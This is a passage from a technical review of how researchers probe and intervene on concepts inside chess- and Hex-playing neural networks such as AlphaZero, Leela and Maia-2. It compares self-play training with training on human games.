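A good probe score doesn't prove that a concept matters to the network's play. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) tested how closely probe scores are related to a concept's importance. They trained Stockfish's network repeatedly on positions generated by Leela, each time leaving out every position that contained a particular concept. Each version then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the data, and the drop in Elo measured the concept's importance.

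| Concept left out of training | Drop in Elo |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The team invented the five-pawn concept to be irrelevant, and leaving it out had no clear effect. Probes detected the bishop-pair and knight-pair concepts almost equally well, yet leaving out the bishop pair lowered Elo about twice as much as leaving out the knight pair. Across the six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the concept's importance was 0.69.

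For the less important concepts, probe accuracy hardly changed even when the training data contained no positions with the concept. A probe can therefore detect a concept that would not have directly helped the network in training. For the queen and bishop-pair concepts, accuracy fell noticeably. The drop in accuracy correlated more closely with a concept's importance than accuracy alone did, at 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for small neural network probes. These correlations are based on only six concepts, and leaving out positions may also have removed other useful knowledge.

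Subtracting an untrained network's probe score did not improve the prediction of importance. The untrained baseline is still useful for showing how much of a probe's accuracy comes from training.

Pálsson and Björnsson also showed that a linear probe can miss information that is present. They trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it. As training went on, the rebuilt positions indicated more and more reliably whether White had a queen, so the 32 numbers must have contained that information. Yet the linear probe's accuracy on those numbers fell. A neural-network probe followed the true trend better, but a more powerful probe brings back the risk that it computes the concept itself instead of finding it in the network.

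### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept by activation patching, which means copying activations from one chess position into the network's processing of another.

For example, suppose two positions are identical except that a black bishop attacks White's queen in only one of them. The network gives queen moves a total probability of 80% when the queen is attacked and 10% when it isn't. (These numbers are invented too.) The researcher runs the network on the position without the attack but, at one layer, replaces the activations for the queen's square with those from the other position. If the probability of queen moves rises to 60%, the copied activations carry much of the information that makes the network respond to the attack. Copying the whole layer would reveal little, because from there on the network would be processing the other position.

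The two positions in such a pair may differ in more than the intended concept. For example, moving the bishop also changes which other squares it attacks. Some concepts can't be separated on the board. If a queen is pinned to its king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Changing activations directly removes the need for a legal position, but it can produce combinations of activations that never occur in normal operation, and the network's output may then be meaningless.

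### Finding features without labels

Sparse autoencoders look for concepts without a list. They are small networks that rewrite a layer's activations $h$ as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. In the simple form given by Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, the features $f$ and the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ are

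$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity. The researcher then examines the positions that activate a feature most strongly and tries to work out what they have in common.

A transcoder is similar in design to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of one of the network's processing steps from that step's input. It therefore approximates a computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the activations at a single point. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of language models, explains that a cross-layer transcoder also predicts what the step's input contributes to the corresponding steps in later layers.

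People can easily see patterns in a handful of chess positions, so these interpretations need checking. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on a Leela network and wrote rules to test their interpretations of some features. A feature for the opponent's knights matched its rule perfectly. Another seemed to mark squares where the opponent's queen threatened checkmate. The rule held in 67% of the cases where that feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases where the rule held. Lin and colleagues attribute such low coverage to a broad concept being split among several narrower features.

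The choice of examples also matters. Poupart picked the most interpretable-looking features by hand. Monroe and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on Maia-3 and annotated the first 20 features from each layer. Since the order of the features is arbitrary, this gives a fairer estimate of how many are interpretable.

Features also provide something to intervene on. Lin and colleagues changed a layer's activations according to

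$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, a\, d$$

where $a$ is how active the feature is, $d$ is the direction in which it shifts the activations, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 removes the feature's contribution. The difference in a move's probability before and after measures the feature's effect on that move.

Changing any activations could disturb the network, so such experiments need a control. When Jiao and colleagues amplified features associated with a relevant concept in Maia-2, its share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 42.7% in the positions they selected. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%, so most of the gain depended on which features were amplified.

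Comparing two networks this way is harder because each gets its own set of features, and there is no automatic way to pair them up. Poupart suggests training autoencoders that share one set of features across networks. The training positions also matter. Lin and colleagues trained their Leela transcoders on human games from Lichess, so the transcoders could miss features that are active mainly in the kinds of positions Leela reaches in self-play.

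### What a fair comparison would require

A fair comparison would test both networks on the same positions, drawn from both human and self-play games, and report the results for each source separately. Positions from human games alone would be closer to the training data of the network trained on human games. The comparison would also test for textbook concepts and for concepts that each kind of training might favour, such as common human mistakes and patterns found in engine games.

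The networks should also match in architecture, size and inputs. Player ratings complicate this because they are useful only to the human-move network. One solution is to train that network on games from a single rating band, as with the original Maia networks. The probes should match in type and in the number of activations they receive. Researchers should probe every layer, since a concept may be easiest to read at different depths in the two networks.

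Strength is harder to control. Stopping self-play training early could produce a network as strong as the human-move one, but the self-play network would also have had less training. A more informative test would compare several self-play networks of different strengths with human-move networks trained on different rating bands. If a concept's probe score depended on strength in the same way in both kinds of network, the source of the games would probably not explain the difference in scores.

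Each regime also needs several training runs. Networks trained the same way from different random weights will differ somewhat, so a difference between regimes counts only if it is larger than that variation. In the AlphaZero study, probing a second training run gave very similar results, but two runs give only a rough idea of the normal variation.

Two of the small networks that Monroe and colleagues trained come close to meeting these conditions. One has 4 million parameters and learned from Leela's games. The other has 5 million and learned from human games. They share most of their architecture, but the one trained on human games receives players' ratings as input, while the one trained on Leela's games receives some extra information about the position. Because both learned from stored games, researchers could remove these differences and repeat the training several times with fairly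 little compute.

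## Chess concepts found in self-play networks

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so it can't have learned any human concepts from them. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues looked for such concepts in every block of the network and at many points in its training.

### Probing AlphaZero

The team took some of their concepts from the hand-written evaluation formula in Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine. The formula combines separate scores for features such as material, king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), and the team treated each score as a concept. They wrote 116 more. Many of these are yes-or-no properties, such as having both bishops, having a pawn pinned to the king, or being able to capture the opponent's queen.

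The team trained AlphaZero for a million steps, using 4,096 self-play positions in each step, and saved copies of the network along the way. For every concept, they fitted a separate probe to each of the 20 blocks in each saved copy. They probed the network without its search. They then charted the results for each concept by depth and training step. Each chart includes the raw board (depth 0) and the untrained network (step 0) as baselines.

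Many concepts followed the same course. Probes did badly on the raw board and on the untrained network, and they continued to do badly until about step 32,000, roughly 3% of the way through training. Scores then rose quickly. From that point on, they typically climbed through the first ten or so blocks and stayed level in the rest. Some concepts behaved differently:

| Concept | Departure from the usual course |
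|---|---|
| The opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Accuracy kept rising throughout the network |
| Stockfish's material score | After about 100,000 steps, it became harder to read from the later blocks |
| Stockfish's threats score | It became easier to read as training went on, then harder again |
| Stockfish's imbalance score | Probes could read it from early blocks but not from the last one |

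Imbalance is an adjustment for particular combinations of pieces, such as a bonus for the bishop pair.

The drop for material is odd, since a network without information about material would play terribly. Perhaps the later blocks combine material with other information, so that a linear probe can no longer separate it. The drop for threats may have another explanation, which is that AlphaZero's assessment of threats moved away from the formula's as the program grew stronger, much as Pálsson and Björnsson suspected of king safety in Stockfish's network. AlphaZero would then have a concept of threats slightly different from the one the programmers wrote down. The probe scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

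### When the label is worse than the network

Some of the probes' largest errors may not have come from the network. McGrath and colleagues took the probe that best predicted Stockfish's total score, which used block 10 of the fully trained network, and examined the positions where its predictions were furthest off. In twelve of them, the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

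Suppose Black's queen has just taken White's queen, and White is about to recapture. Stockfish's formula counts the pieces on the board, so it scores White as a queen down. The score read from AlphaZero's activations is much better for White, as if it already included the recapture.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the two programs' searches explain this. Stockfish searches further when captures are under way, so its formula doesn't need to account for the recapture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to estimate the outcome. If they are right, the network does a small amount of look-ahead, and the probe scores lower because the network's evaluation differs from Stockfish's cruder one. A probe score below 1 therefore doesn't always mean that the network represents a concept incompletely.

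The checkmate threat in the table depends on the opponent's next move, so it is further evidence of look-ahead. The evidence is weaker, because a network could instead learn to recognise the usual mating patterns from the current board, as with the forks described earlier.

### Which concepts go with AlphaZero's evaluations

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from human concepts alone, using

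$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

Here $c$ is a list of concept scores calculated from the board, $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to +1. They fitted this formula separately to each saved copy of the network, so the weights show how closely the value output followed each concept at each stage of training.

In one version, the concepts were just the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing each piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives its value in pawns. After 128,000 steps of learning from the results of its own games, AlphaZero's values were close to the ones people use, which are about 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

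In another version, the concepts were six of Stockfish's scores. Material and space (a player's room behind their own pawns) had weights clearly different from zero after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility took more than 8,000 steps to reach that point, and their weights grew substantially only from about step 32,000, when probes also began to read many concepts well. Imbalance briefly had a small weight, which then fell back to about zero. Probes could find imbalance in the early blocks, so AlphaZero may encode it without using it to evaluate positions.

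This method gives only indirect evidence that AlphaZero uses a concept. A large weight for king safety shows that AlphaZero's evaluations rise and fall with king safety, but the team did not change the network's activations to test whether one causes the other.

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, reached a similar account of the order of learning by studying games between copies of AlphaZero from successive stages of one training run. He did this before he had seen the other results. The copy from step 32,000 won all 100 of its games against the copy from step 16,000, and Kramnik thought the weaker copy lost because it misjudged material in complicated exchanges. The copy from step 64,000 beat the copy from step 32,000 by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws.

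Kramnik found the 64,000-step copy somewhat stronger than the earlier one in every respect, but he thought the main difference was in king safety. The earlier copy underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. By step 128,000, AlphaZero was even better at predicting which attacks would work, and it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material.

### Openings and separate training runs

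If chess concepts had one natural order of discovery, AlphaZero's openings might have developed the way human openings did. McGrath and colleagues compared the two by measuring how widely first moves were spread, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

The entropy of White's first move is 0 bits if White always plays the same move and 4.32 bits if all 20 legal moves are equally likely. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, it was only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone moved the king's pawn two squares (1.e4). By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play, equivalent to fewer than four equally likely moves. AlphaZero's entropy fell from 4.32 bits at the start of training to an average of 2.86 bits at the end, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves.

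Human players began with one favourite opening move and slowly accepted alternatives, while AlphaZero began with all the opening moves and discarded most of them. McGrath and colleagues point out that the human record reflects the shared knowledge of fairly expert players and leaves out their first games, whereas AlphaZero's record follows a single program from its beginner stage. AlphaZero also came to prefer moving the queen's pawn (1.d4), but the team warns against drawing much from this preference because the self-play games were quick and included deliberate randomness.

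AlphaZero quickly found standard human openings. For the first 25,000 training steps, its policy gave opening moves roughly equal probability. By step 60,000, it gave 80% of its probability to four common replies to 1.e4, up from 20% at the start. This change roughly coincided with the jump in probe scores. From this timing alone, McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed some grasp of material and mobility before it could recognise a good opening.

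AlphaZero's move preferences sometimes differed between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, an old and popular opening, White's bishop attacks a black knight on the third move. Black can challenge the bishop with a pawn (3...a6) or bring out the other knight (3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence). Experts long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the top level, and many now rate the two replies as equal. The team trained AlphaZero four times from different random weights, and the table shows the probability each trained network assigned to the two moves.

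| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Knight to f6 (Berlin Defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |

Two of the four runs settled on one move and two on the other, and none divided its probability close to evenly between them. McGrath and colleagues found many other cases of unstable preferences. All four runs used the same kind of training, so a similar difference in openings between a self-play network and one trained on human moves could be due to chance rather than to the training method.

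### The same test on Leela

*Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) used Leela networks from the T30 family to repeat part of the work, because AlphaZero was unavailable. The Leela project trained T30 by self-play and gave it almost the same design as AlphaZero, with 20 convolutional blocks and an input of eight successive positions.

Hammersborg and Strümke probed 12 saved copies of T30 for eight yes-or-no concepts: being in check, an available checkmate, having more pieces than the opponent, threats to either queen, doubled pawns on either side (two pawns of one colour on the same file), and an open file with rooks from both sides. As a control, they fitted probes to random labels.

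T30 came to represent check strongly first, and threats to the queens soon after. Doubled pawns were easier to read from earlier blocks. Hammersborg and Strümke judged the charts for all eight concepts strikingly similar to AlphaZero's, but they compared them by eye. They also couldn't match the two programs' stages of training, because the number of games between saved copies of Leela varied.

The replication is good evidence that AlphaZero's results were not specific to DeepMind's program. But all eight concepts are fairly simple and none is a Stockfish score, so it doesn't show whether Leela's assessment of threats also moves away from Stockfish's formula late in training.

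Hammersborg and Strümke also tried to find out which pieces a network needs to choose a move. They trained a new network to copy the policy of an existing one, while a second component learned to hide as many pieces from it as possible. In most of the puzzles they show, the component left the pieces that mattered to the solution visible. In one simple checkmate puzzle, however, it gave low importance to the king about to be mated. Hammersborg and Strümke suspect that the network could infer the king's position, because a king and rook often stand together in that corner. When they moved the king to a less usual square, its importance rose. A piece can therefore be essential to a move even when the method marks it as unimportant, which limits what the method can show about the use of concepts.

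### Chess on smaller boards

Training an AlphaZero-style network on the full board takes far more computing power than most researchers have. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) instead trained a small network by self-play on each of two smaller versions of chess, using 25,000 games for a 4×5 board and 200,000 for a 6×6 board.

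The small boards also avoid a possible problem with the AlphaZero study, which fitted its probes to positions from human games. No archive of human games exists for these versions, so Hammersborg and Strümke took their test positions from games between saved copies of their own networks, with some random moves for variety. Neither the training nor the testing used human games, but people still chose the four concepts: material advantage, an available checkmate, a threat to the opponent's queen, and being in check.

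On the 4×5 board, material advantage appeared first. The threat to the queen followed after about 30 of the 100 training rounds, and checkmate after about 50. Hammersborg and Strümke think material comes first because even nearly random players win more often with more pieces, since they control more squares and are more likely to checkmate by chance. That could also explain why material was among the first concepts to affect AlphaZero's evaluations.

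Check was the exception, because probes could read it only weakly from the 4×5 network at any stage, even though the network seemed to play perfectly. A search of the whole game had shown that perfect play ends in a draw, and the network drew almost all its games. The weak result for check is surprising because a player in check has few legal moves and must respond at once. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute it to the different proportion of legal to illegal moves on such a small board.

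The 6×6 network did develop a clear representation of check. But it was also larger and had skip connections, which carry a layer's input forward unchanged, so board size may not explain the difference. Either way, the 4×5 result shows that a network can play well without encoding every basic concept in a linearly readable form.

Probes could detect material advantage and available checkmates in the 6×6 network before training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and skip connections. Only the later rise in those two probe scores can be credited to self-play.

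### What search contributes in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested whether an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex makes correct moves in positions built around a particular concept. None of the chess studies above did this. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite edges with an unbroken chain. The program used an eight-layer network on a 9×9 board and won 92% of its games as Black against MoHex, a specialised Hex program.

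The team tested nine concepts from Hex strategy. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, so the opponent can't stop the pieces from connecting. Other concepts concern moves to avoid, such as filling a dead cell, which can't affect the result whoever fills it.

To check that the probes were detecting real Hex patterns, Lovering and colleagues also fitted them to scrambled boards. They moved the contents of every cell to another cell, in the same way for each board. A scrambled board contains as much information as the original, but its patterns mean nothing in Hex. Probes did much better on the real boards.

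For the behavioural tests, the team built positions that the program could win only by answering an attack on the pattern correctly. With a bridge, that means filling the second cell after the opponent fills the first. The program's results on these tests began to improve about halfway through training, generally before the probe results did, and both had levelled off by the end. Two concepts at the edge of the board were exceptions because the probes could easily detect them.

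Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers a concept first, and the network then learns it by matching the search's choices. This may explain how self-play networks acquire human-like concepts. A self-play network can learn to complete a bridge because its search keeps finding that the other moves lose, while a network trained on human moves can learn it by copying players who do so.

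The program did less well at avoiding useless moves, and at the end of training it still wasted moves in about 25% of the tests for dead cells and similar patterns. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to the loss function, which rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one game, the program preferred a move that prolonged play to one that won at once, when it valued both at more than 0.98. AlphaZero's loss function for chess also doesn't depend on the length of the game, so it would give the network little direct incentive to learn a concept that helps a player finish sooner without changing the result.

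The Hex network's final layers most clearly encoded patterns that could win immediately, while its middle layers most clearly encoded patterns with longer-term effects. AlphaZero fits this arrangement, since checkmate threats could be detected with increasing accuracy through its layers. The 6×6 chess network partly fits, since check was easiest to detect near the outputs, but the threat to the queen was easier to detect early on. If this arrangement is general, a comparison of training regimes that probed only one layer could make a concept seem missing when it was encoded at a different depth.

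### What a human-written list can show

These studies strongly suggest that a network doesn't need human games to learn concepts such as material advantage or a threatened queen. Different teams found these concepts in different programs, and in the small-board experiments, even the test positions came from self-play. If a network trained on human moves encodes threats to the queen, it may well have learned to do so from the human games, but it could have learned the same thing from self-play.

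These studies don't show that the two kinds of training produce the same concepts, because none of them tested a network trained on human moves, and people wrote every list of concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* uses sets to describe the problem with human-written lists. If $M$ is the machine's knowledge and $H$ is human knowledge, studying the machine through human concepts can reveal only the overlap, $M \cap H$.

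The same limit applies when comparing two networks. Probes could find every textbook concept equally well in both, even if the human-move network also represented a type of backward bishop move that people often overlook and the self-play network also represented a pattern that no player has named.

Such lists also leave out much of what people know about chess. A computer has to be able to label positions with every concept, so ideas that players recognise but struggle to define are probably missing.

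McGrath and colleagues found that scores for most concepts on their list stopped rising about halfway through AlphaZero's network, so the remaining blocks were either choosing moves or computing things the list didn't cover. To find what the list missed, they used non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks activations into recurring patterns without labels. They could interpret several of the patterns in human terms, but most of those in the later blocks remained unexplained.

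## Chess concepts found in networks trained on human games

Most of what researchers know about concepts in human-move networks comes from Maia-2, and a smaller part from Maia-3. Both networks take players' ratings as an input, so researchers can test, as they can't with AlphaZero, whether a concept disappears when they set the network to imitate a weak player.

### Probes before and after the rating

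Maia-2 first passes a position through twelve convolutional blocks, which turn the board into eight grids with one number per square. Two attention blocks then combine information from the grids. The players' ratings enter only in the attention blocks, where they influence how much each grid draws on the others, so the convolutional blocks compute the same values for a given position at every rating.

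Tang and colleagues fitted linear probes to the activations just before and just after the attention blocks, using 500,000 positions from Lichess games. They published results for eight concepts. Four were Stockfish's overall evaluation and its bonuses and penalties for White's pieces, each scored separately in middlegames and endgames. The other four were yes-or-no properties, such as whether the player to move has two bishops or can capture the opponent's queen.

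Probes placed after the attention blocks predicted the Stockfish scores more accurately when the rating was higher, but the rating made little difference to their accuracy on the yes-or-no properties. Tang and colleagues concluded that skill affects how well Maia-2 represents an overall evaluation, as it does in people, but not how well it represents properties close to the rules.

They also found that the Stockfish scores were harder to read after the attention blocks than before them, and suggested that these blocks adjust for human imperfection. The drop is weak evidence for that, because Stockfish's material score also became harder to read in the later blocks of AlphaZero, which was not trained on human games. The rise with rating is more informative, since only the rating changed.

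The rise could, however, come from what Maia-2's value output forecasts, which is the result of a game between two players of the given ratings. Weak players presumably fail to win from good positions more often, so the forecast for them should depend less on Stockfish's score. The activations just before the outputs might then follow that score less closely at low ratings, even if the network computed it equally well at every rating.

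### 172 concepts at eleven ratings

The 172 yes-or-no concepts in Jiao and colleagues' study fall into five groups.

| Group | Concepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control of squares | 128 | An enemy piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders |
| King and queen safety | 4 | The opponent attacks at least five squares next to the king |
| Forks | 7 | An unpinned knight attacks two or more enemy rooks, queens or kings |
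| Pins | 10 | A player's knight is pinned to their own king |
| Positional structure | 23 | A player has two rooks on one line with nothing between them |

The forks, pins and positional concepts follow the list that McGrath and colleagues used for AlphaZero. The square-control group has two concepts for each of the 64 squares, one for enemy pieces and one for the player's own.

Jiao and colleagues took positions from Lichess games with Stockfish evaluations and ran Maia-2 on them at all eleven rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, always giving both players the same rating. They found 2.28 million positions where Maia-2 chose an inferior move at low ratings but Stockfish's best move from some rating upward. They kept the 1.15 million where the move chosen at the lowest setting was a blunder.

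These positions are uncommon. In Tang and colleagues' tests, Maia-2 switched once from an inferior move to the best one in about 22% of positions. Jiao and colleagues discarded about half of their candidates because the inferior move was not bad enough. Together, these figures suggest that roughly one position in nine would qualify, although they come from different samples.

Jiao and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every concept, rating and attention block. Each probe used up to 10,000 positions, half with the concept and half without. The average accuracy over the 172 concepts was 96.0% after the first attention block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, accuracy varied little across the eleven ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points. Three-quarters of the concepts concern square control, but accuracy was similarly stable in each of the other groups.

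However, training a separate probe for each rating could hide changes in how Maia-2 encodes a concept. If it encoded a pinned knight differently at 1100 and 1900, each rating's probe could still detect it. Jiao and colleagues therefore tested each probe, without refitting it, on activations from the other ratings. Accuracy fell by only about 0.4 points on average. The largest drop came when they applied probes from the highest rating to activations from the lowest, where accuracy was still about 93%. Maia-2 thus encodes these concepts in nearly the same way whether it is imitating a novice or an expert.

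### Do the two studies disagree?

Tang and colleagues reported that some concepts are more readable at some ratings than at others, while Jiao and colleagues later found almost no variation. The concepts that varied in Tang's study were all Stockfish scores, which Jiao's study left out. Both studies found that yes-or-no properties of the board are about equally readable at every rating. The studies also used different positions and scoring methods, but the choice of concepts is enough to explain the different results.

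Maia-2's architecture makes this stability across ratings less surprising. The convolutional blocks do much of the board processing without receiving the rating, and each attention block adds to the activations it receives instead of replacing them. A concept computed by the convolutional blocks could therefore survive at every rating because nothing removed it.

The other is an extra training target. Besides the human's move and the game's result, Maia-2 learns to predict all the legal moves in the position and details of the human's move, such as which piece moved and whether it gave check. Tang and colleagues added this target partly to teach the network objective facts about chess. If a player can capture the queen, that capture is one of the legal moves, and a knight pinned to its king has no legal moves. Training on legal moves therefore teaches Maia-2 some of the concepts directly.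 The legal moves are also the same for a novice and an expert, so training encourages the network to keep this information at every rating.

Maia-2's extra training targets include the player's legal moves, so it may have learned some concepts from the rules and not from predicting what people play, which matters for any comparison with self-play. Other concepts, such as whether an enemy piece has enough defenders, don't follow from the player's legal moves. Tang and colleagues trained a version of Maia-2 without the extra targets to see how much they helped accuracy. Probing that version would show how many of these concepts a network can learn from human moves and results alone.

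Jiao and colleagues also did not report probe scores for an untrained Maia-2, so we can't tell how much training contributed to their 96%. Other studies have used this control, including *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, which probed a language model trained on written records of games. The missing baseline affects claims about what Maia-2 learned more than claims about stability, which are based on comparing one trained network with itself.

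### Retraining the output layer

If concepts can still be read from Maia-2's activations at low ratings, it might be possible to get a better move from the same activations. Jiao and colleagues tested this by retraining only the model's output layer, which holds 8.2% of its parameters.

Suppose an enemy bishop attacks the player's undefended rook. At a low rating, Maia-2 predicts a pawn move that lets the bishop capture the rook, and at a high rating it predicts a move that takes the rook to safety. The relevant concept is that the piece on the rook's square has more attackers than defenders. A move "addresses" this concept if it moves the rook away or defends it.

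For each concept, the team selected positions where the concept was present, the best move addressed it, and the move chosen at the lowest rating was a blunder that did not. They found at least 500 such positions for 71 of the 172 concepts and trained a separate output layer for each. Training minimised

$$-\sum_i \sum_e \log p_c(a_i^* \mid h_{i,e})$$

Here $h_{i,e}$ is the activations for position $i$ at rating $e$, $a_i^*$ is the best move in that position, and $p_c$ is the probability that the output layer for concept $c$ gives that move. The sum over $e$ means the layer had to give the best move at every rating. The rest of the network stayed fixed, so the activations, and therefore the probe scores, could not change.

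The table compares the retrained layers with the unchanged network and includes the results of a second experiment, described below. Each entry is the share of test positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move.

| Rating | Unchanged | Output layer retrained | Concept features amplified | Random features amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 82.8% | 42.7% | 16.3% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 85.4% | 57.3% | 45.6% |
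| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 87.0% | 69.8% | 62.9% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 88.3% | 81.9% | 78.1% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 91.2% | 90.7% | 89.4% |

The team chose only positions that the unchanged network gets wrong at the lowest setting, below 1100, and right at the highest. The table omits the highest setting. Its first row combines the lowest setting with the 1100–1199 setting, so the 14.4% in that row comes entirely from the latter.

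At ratings where Maia-2 had originally missed the best move, the share of its moves that failed to address the concept fell from 93.7% to 4.1% after retraining. The share that were blunders fell from 52.5% to 8.0%.

The new layers trained on examples from every rating, so they might have learned special rules for low-rating activations. To test this, Jiao and colleagues trained another set of layers on activations from the highest setting only. These layers still chose the best move in 80.0% of positions below 1200.

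Cross-entropy training probably explains that result, because it keeps widening the correct move's lead even after that move ranks first. The original layer already ranked the best move first in all these positions at the highest setting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rook move scores 1 point more than the pawn move at the highest rating and 1 point less at the lowest. If retraining widens the lead at the highest rating to 5 points, and lowering the rating still reduces that lead by about 2, the rook move stays ahead by 3. If this explanation is right, a low rating changes the moves' relative scores without erasing the information that favours the better one.

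The original output layer can't cause Maia-2's weaker play at low ratings, because it doesn't receive the rating and applies the same weights at every setting. The attention blocks must change the activations in a way that lowers the best move's score or raises the blunder's. Retraining the last layer compensates for this change but doesn't show what it is.

### What the retrained layers were told

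Retraining could only draw on information already in the low-rating activations, but Jiao and colleagues also made each layer's task easier by selecting the positions. They trained and tested the layer for the threatened rook only on positions where dealing with that threat was right. The task therefore left out a decision that players face in ordinary games, where they may have a threatened rook, a chance to capture a knight and a weak king all at once, and must decide which matters most.

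On positions chosen for other concepts, each retrained layer did worse on average than the unchanged network at every rating from 1200 up. The researchers take this as a sign that retraining recovered the use of a particular concept rather than just producing a stronger player. It also means that none of the layers could replace the original in ordinary play. The researchers did not report a layer trained on all 71 concepts together, which would show whether the low-rating activations also contain enough information to choose between concepts.

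Weak players may struggle partly with judging which threats matter. Many club players would spot an attack on their rook if someone asked them about it, but play a pawn move because they were thinking about something else. Similarly, Maia-2 at a low rating could encode a threat without having a good estimate of its importance. The probes did not look for such estimates. Tang and colleagues did probe for Stockfish evaluations, which are closer to measuring importance, and found them harder to read from the network at low ratings.

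### Amplifying concepts inside the network

Retraining changes how the network uses its activations, so it can't show that the original Maia-2 uses the concepts. To investigate this, Jiao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on what the second attention block adds to the activations. They ranked the resulting 16,384 features by how well each separated positions with a concept from positions without it.

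They then multiplied the activity of the best-matching features and used the unchanged output layer to choose a move. For each concept and rating, they tried amplifying between one and 20 features by factors of two to 20, chose the settings that most often produced the best move in training positions, and measured the effect on new positions. At low ratings, this helped much more than amplifying random features, as the table shows. Probe accuracy on the altered activations rose by less than one percentage point on average, so the change in moves did not come from making a previously undetectable concept detectable.

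This is the best evidence that the concepts affect Maia-2's moves. When the features for a threatened rook become more active, the network's own output layer tends to favour a move that deals with the threat. But a factor of 20 could push activations well beyond anything in normal play, and a feature that accompanies a concept may carry other useful information. Jiao and colleagues did not report suppressing the features at a high rating to see whether Maia-2 starts to blunder, which would test whether its good moves normally depend on them.

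Amplification also recovered much less than retraining did. The features may have captured only part of each concept, or the rating may also change other things, such as how attractive the blunder looks. Jiao and colleagues say that their results do not rule out other mechanisms.

As with the Greek gift, training a network to predict both novices and experts encourages this gap between encoding and use. AlphaZero, which learned by self-play, also seemed to encode Stockfish's imbalance score without using it in its evaluations. But self-play doesn't similarly encourage a network to detect an important threat and then choose a move that ignores it.

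### What would a network learn from weak players alone?

The Maia-2 experiments don't show that predicting weak players' moves teaches a network the same concepts as predicting strong players' moves. Maia-2 uses the same weights at every rating setting, and it learned those weights from players at all levels. It may encode a pin at the 1100 setting only because predicting the moves of players rated 1900 required it.

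Training a network only on weak players' games would still encourage it to learn many of the concepts. Even weak players respond to many attacks on their queens, and their opponents often capture the queens they leave undefended, so detecting these attacks helps the network predict both moves and results. The networks in *Transcendence* that outplayed the weak players they had learned from also suggest that such players' games contain a good deal of information about sound moves.

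It is less clear whether networks learn concepts that weak players seldom act on. If players rated 1100 almost never exploit a certain kind of pin, detecting it would hardly improve a network's predictions, and a network with limited capacity might encode something else instead.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained each of the nine original Maia networks on a single rating band, so researchers could test the effect of player rating directly by running all nine on one set of positions and fitting the same 172 probes to each. If the scores were as flat across ratings as Maia-2's, even the weakest players' games would be enough for a network to learn the concepts. If the scores rose from the 1100 network to the 1900 network, much of Maia-2's stability would probably come from its shared weights. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

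Each rating band has only one network, so a difference between two neighbouring bands could come from their random starting weights. A steady trend across all nine would be harder to explain that way. Differences in the networks' moves can't establish whether they learned different concepts. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the Maia network for 1100-rated players solved a mate-in-one puzzle rated 1500, but the network for 1700-rated players did not. This shows that a network trained on weak players can find a checkmate, but one puzzle is not enough to infer that the 1700 network lacks the concept.

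### Other limits of the Maia-2 results

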